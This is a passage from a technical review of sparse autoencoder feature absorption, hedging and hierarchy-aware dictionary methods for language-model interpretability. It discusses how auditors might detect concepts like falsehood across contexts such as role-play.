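where $p_{\text{both}}$ is the chance that both concepts are present. This falls steadily as $\delta$ grows, so gradient descent on an L1 loss can slide all the way to full absorption. An L0 penalty gives no benefit until $\delta$ reaches 1 and latent 1 switches off completely.

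An experiment with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents confirmed this. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only alongside a more common one, the SAE learned the absorbing code for that pair and still recovered the other two. Since the SAE had a latent available for every feature, having too few latents can't explain the absorption. Absorption also appeared in a version of TopK.

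Absorption can be partial, with the general latent firing more weakly alongside the narrower one instead of staying silent. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent fired at 0.22 for a strength of 1, at 0.12 for 0.9 and not at all for 0.75. In another run, where the narrower feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1 when the general feature was alone. So partial absorption can occur even when the narrower concept doesn't always imply the general one.

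### The first-letter experiments

The researchers measured absorption in language models using the first letter of each token, because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word's token. They fitted a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the rest. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

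No dictionary's letter latents matched the probes' average F1. In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter latents gave few false alarms but missed many tokens, and in dictionaries with a high L0 it was the other way round.

The "short" latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's cosine. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. To check whether the model used this absorbed direction for "short", the researchers set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's score (logit) for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong ones. The drop was more than 6 for the "short" latent and well below 0.5 for every other latent.

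That result alone could mean the model was using some other information about the word. So the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, and the large effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model was getting the first letter from the part of the latent that pointed along "starts with S".

They turned this case into a general metric, the absorption rate:

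1. Use k-sparse probes to find a letter's main latents, adding latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate how much removing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter.
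4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and those with lower L0.

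*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports absorption rates for 36 other SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, using a later version of the metric. TopK dictionaries with about 65,000 latents absorbed 22 to 32% of tokens at an L0 of 20 to 40. At an L0 of 160 or more, no TopK dictionary of any width exceeded 2.4%. ReLU dictionaries never exceeded 7.8%, but below an L0 of about 50, their supposed letter latents fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent made up for the misses. A low absorption rate can therefore mean that the dictionary has no proper latent for the concept.

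*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, also shows the effect of width. Absorption got worse for every type of SAE tested as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The increase was small only for Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations on its own.

### What the absorbing latents represent

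An absorbing latent often fires on tokens outside the general concept, although the "short" example suggests that it covers a strict subset. In one TopK dictionary that *A Geometric View* examines, the latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and a latent for the letter sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them. But only 56% of the tokens that activate the "st" latent begin with S. Others have "st" in the middle, such as "isStatic". Across the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of an absorbing latent's tokens didn't begin with the letter it absorbed.

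Absorption can also be spread across many latents. In a TopK dictionary with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, a typical letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. Adding one narrower latent to the label would therefore cover very few of the absorbed tokens.

In TopK dictionaries with 20 active latents allowed, the general latent usually had a positive pre-activation on tokens where only a narrower latent fired, but it ranked too low to be among the 20. Its pre-activation was positive on 85 to 96% of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. An auditor could therefore check a TopK latent's pre-activation before treating a zero as evidence that the concept is absent. This signal may be hard to use, because the general latent's median rank was between 500 and 2,900 in dictionaries with 80 or more active latents.

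Most misses had causes other than absorption. Across all 36 dictionaries, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed met the criteria for absorption. The latent for B, for example, missed many Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", whose first letter the model itself represents only weakly.

### Narrow dictionaries blend concepts instead

If wide dictionaries have more absorption, an auditor might prefer a narrow one. But narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, feature hedging, in which a latent mixes correlated concepts because there aren't enough latents to represent each one separately. Chanin and colleagues show how one turns into the other. In their single-latent experiment, the latent read and added roughly $v + 0.25u$, where $v$ is the general concept and $u$ the narrower one. With a second latent available, the first reads $v - u$ and adds $v$. Extra width therefore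 changes the sign of $u$ in what the general latent reads:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure to reduce reconstruction error |
| Does the narrower concept have its own latent? | Yes | No |
| What the general latent reads | The general concept minus the narrower one | The general concept plus some of the narrower one |
| What the general latent adds | The general direction | A tilted direction |
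| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |

Hedging can occur whenever two concepts are correlated. When the second feature was somewhat more likely to occur if the first was present, the latent mixed the two under a weak L1 penalty but not under a stronger one. When the second feature was less likely to occur if the first was present, the latent learned a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help. A dictionary with room for both features recovered them in both cases.

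Hedging can also make a latent's response vary with context. Suppose false statements are rare in encyclopaedia text, so a latent for falsehood reads $v - 0.25u$, where $v$ is the direction for falsehood and $u$ is the direction for encyclopaedia text. A false statement in encyclopaedia text then gives a pre-activation of 0.75 rather than 1, and a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 would set it to zero.

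Chanin and colleagues looked at one example in a real SAE by adding a single latent to its existing 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. It had apparently represented part of the narrower concept until that concept got its own latent.

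Fixing one of these faults can worsen the other. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training kept the general latent active when a narrower one fired. But Chanin and colleagues find that the smaller nested parts hedge more, because they act as dictionaries with few latents.

### Too few or too many active latents

Allowing too few latents to fire has much the same effect as having too few in the dictionary. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with five features, of which two were active on average. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized a second SAE with the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features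 each picked up some of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, those latents picked up a negative amount of that direction instead.

In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a dictionary trained with L0 set to 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Someone who chose between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity, as much of the literature does, would reject the correct dictionary.

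An L0 of 18 also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent. Starting with too low an L0 was hard to undo. SAEs whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 during training kept many incorrect latents, while those whose L0 fell from 20 recovered the correct ones.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions:

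$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Latents that mix in the same correlated concepts point in more similar directions, which raises this average. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the SAEs also did best across more than 100 probing tasks at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The average is better for ruling out L0s that are too low than for finding the best one, because for one layer of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0s.

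Other tests give better results at a lower L0. *A is for Absorption* found the cleanest single latents for first letters at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests. The best L0 seems to depend on whether the auditor wants one latent per concept or is willing to combine several.

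Raising L0 as far as possible nearly eliminates absorption, but it isn't a good solution either. In one series of TopK dictionaries in *A Geometric View*, the chance that a letter's general latent fired when a narrower one did rose from 41% at an L0 of 40 to 91% at 160 and 99% at 640. But at 640, a typical letter latent had few gaps because it fired far too broadly. It fired on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine different letters, and only about 16% of the tokens that activated it began with its own letter.

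### A different meaning of absorption

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for nearly the reverse problem, in which narrower concepts collapse into a general one. Their dictionary might have a latent for fruit and none for apples, bananas or pears. Suppose each narrower concept adds $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared direction, $r_i$ is specific to that concept and perpendicular to everything else, and $\alpha$ is the size of the specific part. If $k$ of them are present, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. A single latent along $v$ costs $\lambda$ but loses all the specific parts, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

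$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5 for two concepts and about 0.31 for five. When only one concept is present, the general latent never gives a lower loss, because either code uses one latent and only the general one leaves an error. This kind of collapse is therefore unlikely for mutually exclusive contexts, such as an exam and a role-play, if the dictionary has room for a latent for each.

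Zhang and colleagues compared losses directly on artificial data, and the comparison matched the boundary in all 30 settings they tried. Trained TopK SAEs came close to it in 12 of 16. The result helps predict when specific latents will disappear, but it does not predict gaps in a general latent, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two.

### When the narrower concept is a context

A false statement in role-play is still a false statement, so "false statement in role-play" can absorb "false statement" just as "short" absorbs "starts with S". Let $v$ now be the direction for falsehood and $u$ the direction for role-play. If a wide dictionary has a composed latent that adds $v + u$, also activating the general latent for falsehood would only increase the sparsity penalty. The general latent then fires on false statements everywhere except in role-play. Such gaps appear in exactly the settings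 that are common enough in the training data to have a specialised latent.

A narrower dictionary might have no room for a composed latent. It could still let the role-play latent itself add $v + u$, but this causes errors on true statements in role-play, where the best it can do is to fire at half strength and leave a squared error of 0.5. If a share $q$ of the statements in role-play are false, absorption pays only when

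$$q\lambda > 0.5\,(1 - q)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, as in the earlier derivation, $q$ must be above about 83%. Ordinary role-play probably doesn't meet that threshold, but a parody news site might.

The case for absorption by contexts rests mostly on this kind of arithmetic, because the experiments above used spelling and word categories. The finding that absorbing latents often fire well outside the general concept makes such absorption more plausible, since a context such as role-play also overlaps with falsehood without being part of it.

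### Telling absorption from rotation

In both absorption and rotation, the general latent stops firing in a new context and another latent fires instead. Under absorption, a false statement in role-play still adds $v$ to the model's activations, and only the dictionary's description of that vector changes, whereas under rotation the statement adds a different vector.

A linear probe can therefore separate the two. Fit it on true and false statements with no preceding text, freeze it, and apply it to the same statements in role-play. Then fit a second probe within role-play and see which latents supply the frozen probe's direction:

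| Why the latent is silent | Frozen probe | Probe refitted in role-play | Latents that supply the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Works | Works | A narrower latent |
| Context lowers the latent's pre-activation | Works | Works | None, or too little |
| The concept's direction rotates | Weakens, fails or reverses | Works | Little of the direction is there to supply |
| The model doesn't represent the concept there | Fails | Fails | None |

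To measure how much of the direction a latent supplies, *A is for Absorption* suggests comparing the latent's contribution with the whole activation. For a probe direction $p$, latent $i$ supplies the share

$$\frac{f_i(x)\, d_i \cdot p}{x \cdot p}$$

A share near 1 doesn't by itself establish absorption. If $p = v$ and a composed latent rebuilds the whole activation, the share is 1 whether or not the falsehood vector has rotated. With no rotation, the activation is $v + u$ and its projection onto $p$ is 1; if role-play rotates the vector by 68°, the projection is only 0.375, but the latent supplies all of it in both cases. The auditor should first check that the gap between true and false statements along $p$ is about as large in role-play as elsewhere, and only then ask which latent accounts for it.

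A frozen probe can also stay accurate when the direction changes, because it can transfer almost perfectly between directions 68° apart if the classes are well separated. Comparing the difference vectors from the two-by-two test with their noise ceiling is safer. If the frozen probe's predictions reverse, it may have been tracking what the current role would say, as may have happened when Gemma played a chakra guru.

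### Measuring absorption beyond spelling

The main limitation of the absorption metric is that it needs a correct label for every example. First letters are easy to look up, but to test for deception, an auditor would need correctly labelled examples from every context of interest. Karvonen and colleagues note that tests of this kind cover only a small fraction of the concepts in a language model. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the first-letter test to families of concepts, but this still requires labels. *A Geometric View* also counts absorption without a probe, by finding tokens where a narrower latent fires and the general ones don't. Its counts correlate at 0.975 with the probe-based rate across TopK dictionaries, but they depend on the same labels.

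The original metric probably undercounts absorption. It requires the main latents to be completely off and one other latent to have a dominant effect, so it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter from the word's token to the position where the model answers, so removing a latent at the word no longer affects the answer. The version in *SAEBench* avoids these problems by measuring each latent's share of the probe direction, with a threshold of 40%, but it doesn't directly show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

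The reliability of the absorption metric is also uncertain. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the measures in *SAEBench* and found that two often gave misleading results. The audit left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific fault and doesn't measure general quality. A small difference in absorption between two dictionaries may therefore not mean much.

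The paired statements from the two-by-two test already provide the labels needed to measure absorption across contexts. An auditor could find the main latents for falsehood using statements with no preceding text, then calculate the absorption rate for the same statements in an exam, a role-play and a long conversation. If the rate is 2% in exams and 30% in role-play, the latents need to be relabeled or supplemented with others before anyone relies on them in role-play. A low rate on first letters doesn't replace this test, since a dictionary could have reliable letter latents and still have falsehood latents that fail to fire on some false statements.

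## Dictionaries trained to keep general concepts whole

Raising L0 closes most of the gaps that absorption leaves in a general latent, but eventually it makes latents fire far too broadly. Several research groups have instead changed how they train the dictionary. Their methods mostly address hierarchy, by trying to keep a latent for a general concept, such as "false statement", active when a latent for a narrower one also fires. None of these methods lets a latent's direction rotate with context, but they do change how a dictionary represents a concept whose direction rotates, sometimes in ways that make an auditor's job harder.

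### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, nested like Russian dolls. The first 2,000 latents might form one dictionary and the first 6,000 the next. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the main part of the loss is the sum of their errors:

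$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, and each latent has the same strength $f_i(x)$ in every term.

To see why this discourages absorption, take the latents for "starts with S" and "short" again, and suppose that only the first belongs to the smaller dictionary. The activation for "short" is $v + u$. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ per active latent, the costs on that word are:

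| Code | Error of the smaller dictionary | Error of the full dictionary | Latents active | Ordinary loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Absorbing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

If the general latent is inactive, the smaller dictionary cannot reconstruct $v$. The resulting error increases the loss far more than an extra active latent would.

The researchers tested the method on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes starting at 2,048. They compared it with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens instead of the number on each token. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and a typical first letter needed one latent instead of three. The share of variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer.

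In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and had latents for individual names.

The protection works only when the general latent and the narrower one are in different nested parts. In the Gemma dictionary, more than half of the latents belong only to the largest part, where nothing stops one from absorbing another. The latents for a rare concept such as deception may well all be in that group.

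Nesting also causes some hedging, which Chanin and colleagues found to be worse in the smaller parts. Suppose that a share $q$ of S words are "short", and that the general latent fires at strength 1 on all of them and adds $v + tu$. The smaller dictionary does better with some tilt towards $u$, and minimising the nested loss gives

$$t = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

If a fifth of S words were "short", $t$ would be 0.11. An ordinary dictionary with room for both latents could have no tilt.

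The same arithmetic applies to a concept whose direction rotates between contexts. In the earlier derivation, the concept's directions in two equally common contexts are 68° apart. If the smaller dictionary has room for only one latent for this concept, using a blended latent there, with a correction for each context outside the smaller dictionary, gives a loss of $0.3125 + 2\lambda = 0.51$. Putting one context's latent in the smaller dictionary and the other's outside gives a loss of $0.5 + \lambda = 0.6$. Nested training therefore favours the blended latent over the two context-specific latents that ordinary training favours. At this penalty, nested training favours a latent that fires in both contexts for rotations up to about 78°.

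A blended latent would suit an auditor who only wants to know when the concept is present, because that one latent would fire in both contexts. But its direction would be about 34° from the concept's direction in each context, so steering or removing it would be less precise. In a full flip, the two directions could not be blended, so the auditor would need a latent for each context.

Nesting makes the early latents general, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that it doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will recur in another training run or at a different sparsity.

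### Penalising similar latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, leave the architecture alone and add a penalty for latents that share one concept between them. For each latent $i$, they find the latent $j(i)$ with the most similar direction. They then add

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|Z_i\| + \|Z_{j(i)}\|\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two directions (zero if it is negative) and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s strengths on every token in the batch.

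The lengths $\|Z_i\|$ discourage splitting. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 on 100 tokens. If one latent covers them all, its length is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. If two latents cover 50 tokens each, their lengths add up to 14.1, but the L1 penalty is the same because the total strength is the same.

Absorption also increases the total length. If a narrower concept accompanies the general one on 10 of the 100 tokens, separate latents have lengths of 10 and 3.2, or 13.2 in total, while the absorbing code has lengths of 9.5 and 4.5, or 14.0 in total. An L1 penalty, by contrast, is lower for the absorbing code, at 104 against 110 for the separate latents. The separate latents are also perpendicular, so their cosine is zero and C2R doesn't penalise them at all.

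Jin and colleagues describe this as a theoretical guarantee, but it has a condition. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the general concept that has moved into the narrower latent. The total length increases with $\alpha$ only when

$$\alpha \geq \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

where $A$ is the total squared strength of the general concept on tokens where it appears alone, and $B$ is that of the narrower concept's own part. The median ratio $A/B$ in their data was about 82, which puts the boundary at 0.10. The lengths alone would therefore leave about a tenth of the general concept in the narrower latent, and only the cosine term works against the rest. The condition held for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs they checked.

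They trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 100, with five random seeds for each method. The KL score measures how closely the model's output with reconstructed activations matches its normal output, with 1 as a perfect match:

| Method | Absorption rate | KL score |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE, which penalises similar directions | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
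| C2R | 0.066 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |

C2R reduced absorption by about two-thirds with no loss in reconstruction. The 95% intervals for C2R and OrtSAE overlap, so the more elaborate penalty may be no better than the simple one. Matryoshka absorbed least and lost only 0.0024 in KL score. The ranking differed in Qwen3 8B, where even BatchTopK absorbed less than 1%.

Jin and colleagues also present the low similarity between C2R's latents as evidence that C2R learns fewer combinations. This is weak evidence, because the penalty directly reduces that similarity.

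C2R could be a poor choice when a concept's direction rotates between contexts. If the rotation is small, two context-specific latents for falsehood have similar directions, which C2R penalizes as redundant. At a rotation of 26° the weight $\rho^2$ is 0.81, so the penalty strongly pushes the latents to merge or move apart. At 68° the weight is only 0.14. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately aligned, but they didn't test it across contexts.

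### Parents and children in a tree

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the encoder. They arrange the latents in layers and give each one at most one parent from an earlier layer. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does:

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss is nested as in a Matryoshka SAE, so the earlier layers must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. During training, the method periodically assigns new parents to latents that have stopped firing.

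The gate prevents a child latent from fully absorbing its parent, because silencing the parent would also silence the child. But the parent can still fire very weakly. Cao and colleagues found a latent for time expressions ("weekdays", "morning") that fired weakly whenever another latent fired on "Republican" or "Democrat". Firing patterns alone make the political latent look like a child of the time latent, so they also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept, which they estimate with a linear probe.

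On GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs showed about as much absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. Pairs of latents in the tree also met both conditions for a parent and child more often than pairs from other SAEs did. Cao and colleagues list a high number of dead latents as the main drawback.

Giving each child latent only one parent is a problem for concepts that depend on context. "False statement in role-play" has two natural parents, "false statement" and "role-play". If training attaches it to "role-play", the gate doesn't keep the general "false statement" latent active, and that latent can still stay inactive on every false statement in role-play.

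Rotation can also make the gate block a latent that should fire. Suppose the general falsehood latent is the parent of a latent for role-play falsehoods, but role-play rotates the falsehood direction so far that the parent no longer fires. The gate then keeps the child from firing too, even if the child's direction is exactly right. An auditor would see neither latent fire, where an ordinary dictionary would have shown one active.

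### Latents with several parents

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow a latent to have no parent, one parent or several. Their method, AG-SAE, alternates between building a graph of the latents and retraining the dictionary to fit it. It accepts a set of parents only if they are usually all active when the child is, if their combined contribution resembles the child's, and if the child improves the reconstruction beyond what the parents provide. To reduce absorption, it splits each child's direction into

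$$d_c = \sum_{p} \delta_{cp}\, d_p + r_c$$

and moves the parts along the parents' directions $d_p$ back to the parents. The child keeps the remainder $r_c$.

Shen and colleagues compared several dictionaries on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled links between latents and counted those that held up on new activations, weren't redundant and made sense to a language model that judged the latents' labels without knowing the method:

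| Method | L0 | Absorption rate | Variance explained | Links that passed all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 50 | 51.4% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka, graph added afterwards | 50 | 12.7% | 68.0% | 25.4% |
| Tree SAE | 41 | 5.1% | 66.3% | 18.8% |
| AG-SAE | 50 | 9.2% | 67.0% | 69.6% |

AG-SAE has an advantage on the first two checks because they resemble the criteria it uses to build its graph. Its lead is smaller on the third, where the language model judged that 77% of its single-parent links made sense, compared with 69% for the ordinary SAE. Still, Tree SAE's low score is a reason to be cautious about the results of Cao and colleagues, who used a smaller model and their own test of what counts as a valid pair.

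The evidence for AG-SAE is promising, but it comes only from its developers. Its graph also doesn't prove that a direction has stayed fixed. In a showcase example, a latent for "appellant" has three parents that together account for 55% of its squared contribution. In the earlier calculation, a composed latent for "false statement in role-play" left 43% unexplained after a 68° rotation, so its parents would account for 57%. Shen and colleagues present the "appellant" fit as a success, but it is no better than the fit we would expect after a large rotation.

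### Directions learned from changes in meaning

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, come closest to addressing the problem of context, although their method isn't an SAE for activations. They take 1,400 sentences and give each one about 24 paraphrases and 21 versions with a changed meaning. They then learn 256 directions, called atoms, that reconstruct the difference between a sentence and its changed versions but respond little to the paraphrases.

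In the full version of the method, the original sentence can adjust each atom:

$$a_j(x) = (1 + r_j(x))\, a_j, \qquad -1 < r_j(x) < 1$$

Context can therefore shrink an atom almost to nothing or nearly double it, but can't rotate or flip it. But a concept built from two atoms could still rotate. For example, if context multiplies one of two equal, perpendicular atoms by 1.5 and the other by 0.5, their sum rotates by about 27°.

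Ahtesham and Zhong divided the strength of the atoms' response to changes in meaning by the strength of their response to paraphrases. On new versions of known sentences, this ratio was between 1.26 and 2.19 in seven models, compared with about 1 or less when the same method was trained only to reconstruct. On entirely new sentences, it ranged from 0.94 to 1.65. Removing an edited sentence's active atoms moved the model's predictions towards those for the original sentence, by a median of 7 to 29% depending on the model.

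This is reasonable evidence that some directions for meaning are stable under rewording. However, passive voice and formal style change the context much less than role-play does, and the experiments include no long conversations.

### A test of learned hierarchies

A dictionary can have low absorption and still organise its concepts badly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) give criteria for a good hierarchy. A parent should be more general than its children, and the children should resemble one another. The parent should be active whenever a child is, usually at least as strongly, and its strength should rise and fall with the child's. When the parent is active, at least one child should often be active too.

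They compared six types of SAE, including ordinary TopK, two kinds of Matryoshka and H-SAE, which has an explicit hierarchy. They trained the SAEs on image representations from three encoders. For every type except H-SAE, they built the hierarchy from how often latents fired together on 500,000 images and scored it on another 500,000.

Some of the results are intuitive. One hierarchy has a latent for birds, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below chickens. The bird group also includes angels, presumably because they have wings. Another hierarchy puts swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", apparently because the image encoder learned from captions.

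Ordinary TopK SAEs had sensible groups of latents, but the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. Matryoshka SAEs with nested dictionaries had more consistent strengths, but their parents were hardly more general than their children. A version that nests the number of active latents instead was the only one with many latents below the second level. H-SAE forces parents and children to fire together, and they did so reliably, but the children were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

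Every method also showed partial absorption, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which parent latents tended to activate more weakly as their child latents activated more strongly. For an auditor who flags a latent only when its activation exceeds some threshold, a weakened latent may be as bad as an inactive one.

The study used only images and did not include C2R or Tree SAE. It also measured how general a latent is only roughly, by the similarity of the images that activate it. But the main trends were similar for all three encoders and agree with Shen and colleagues' finding that a graph added to an ordinary SAE had more valid links than a Tree SAE. An auditor should look at examples of both a latent and its parent before assuming that the parent is a more general version of the same concept.

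### Can the benchmark scores be trusted?

Most of these comparisons use SAEBench. Chanin audited its measures by scoring the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracking scores during training, and scoring SAEs trained on artificial activations with 16,384 known features.

Two measures failed badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then removes the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias goes away. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class and checks whether this harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell during training, which wrongly suggests that an untrained SAE is better. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.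 Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with how well a dictionary matched the true directions.

Matryoshka SAEs clearly led on these two measures, but an auditor should not count those leads in their favor. The evidence on absorption is separate, and three research groups have found that Matryoshka SAEs show much less absorption than ordinary ones.

The most reliable measure was a version of k-sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Its results differed by only about 0.2% across repeated runs on the same SAE, but it still did not reliably distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and on several other measures a different version scored best for each seed. Small differences on a leaderboard are therefore a poor basis for choosing a dictionary.

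*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026), which Chanin cites, reports a more basic problem, which is that baselines with random features match trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. A high score on these tests is therefore not evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts. A probe choosing among tens of thousands of random latents may pick a few that correlate with the label by chance. An auditor can check for this by running the same test on a random dictionary with the same width and L0.

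### Which dictionary to choose

The choice of dictionary depends on the result of the two-by-two test. If a concept's direction barely changes between contexts, absorption is the main concern, and a Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of around 100 is a sensible starting point. C2R is an alternative for someone who can't spare the extra training time. Tree SAE and AG-SAE are worth trying mainly when the auditor needs explicit links between latents.

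If the direction rotates a lot between contexts, an ordinary wide dictionary may be the better choice because its loss favours a separate latent for each context, though the auditor then has to find and label them all. No benchmark described here puts the same statement into two contexts. Whichever dictionary the auditor picks, the final comparison should therefore use the paired statements from the two-by-two test, with at least two training seeds and a random control.

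| Method | Fault addressed | Likely effect if the direction rotates | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Absorption and splitting | One blended latent with corrections | Absorption down from 0.49 to 0.05 at an L0 of 40; large drops in two other groups' tests | Variance explained down from 72% to 70%; 50% more training time; some hedging |
| C2R | Absorption and splitting | May merge context-specific latents or push them apart | Absorption down from 0.191 to 0.066 over five seeds | No loss in reconstruction; may suppress concepts with similar directions |
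| Tree SAE | Absorption of a parent by its child | A silent parent also silences the child | Absorption similar to Matryoshka on GPT-2 small; few valid links in the test by Shen and colleagues | More dead latents; only one parent each |
| AG-SAE | Absorption, including by latents with several parents | Links may survive and hide the rotation | Absorption down from 51% to 9%; 70% of links valid; developers' tests only | Repeated graph-building and retraining; no loss in variance explained |
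| Invariant Atoms | Directions that mix meaning with wording | Can rescale an atom but not rotate it | Prefers meaning to wording in seven models, less reliably on new sentences | Needs paraphrases and edited sentences; doesn't reconstruct whole activations |

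## Concepts laid out on curves and surfaces

An exam and a role-play are separate contexts, so a dictionary can in principle hold one latent for each. Some concepts, such as temperature or the year, vary continuously instead. As the value changes, its vector moves along a curve in activation space, and no short list of directions matches every point exactly.

Researchers call such a curve or surface a manifold. It has an intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, and an embedding dimension, the number of perpendicular directions needed to contain it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle specifies a position on it, but an embedding dimension of two.

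### Days and months in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) give the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They clustered the dictionary directions of SAEs for GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by cosine similarity, then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time. In GPT-2, one cluster placed the days of the week in order around a circle. Two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral had circles for days and months.

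A circle in a plot might play no part in the model's behaviour, so they tested it with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered only 8, although it has the circle too. The intervention on the two larger models had three steps:

1. Reduce the activations at the day's token to their five main axes of variation, and fit a linear map from these to a circle with the days about 51° apart.
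2. On a question about Monday, set the circular coordinates to those of another day, such as Thursday, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions.
3. Measure how far the model's preference moves from the original answer to the answer for Thursday.

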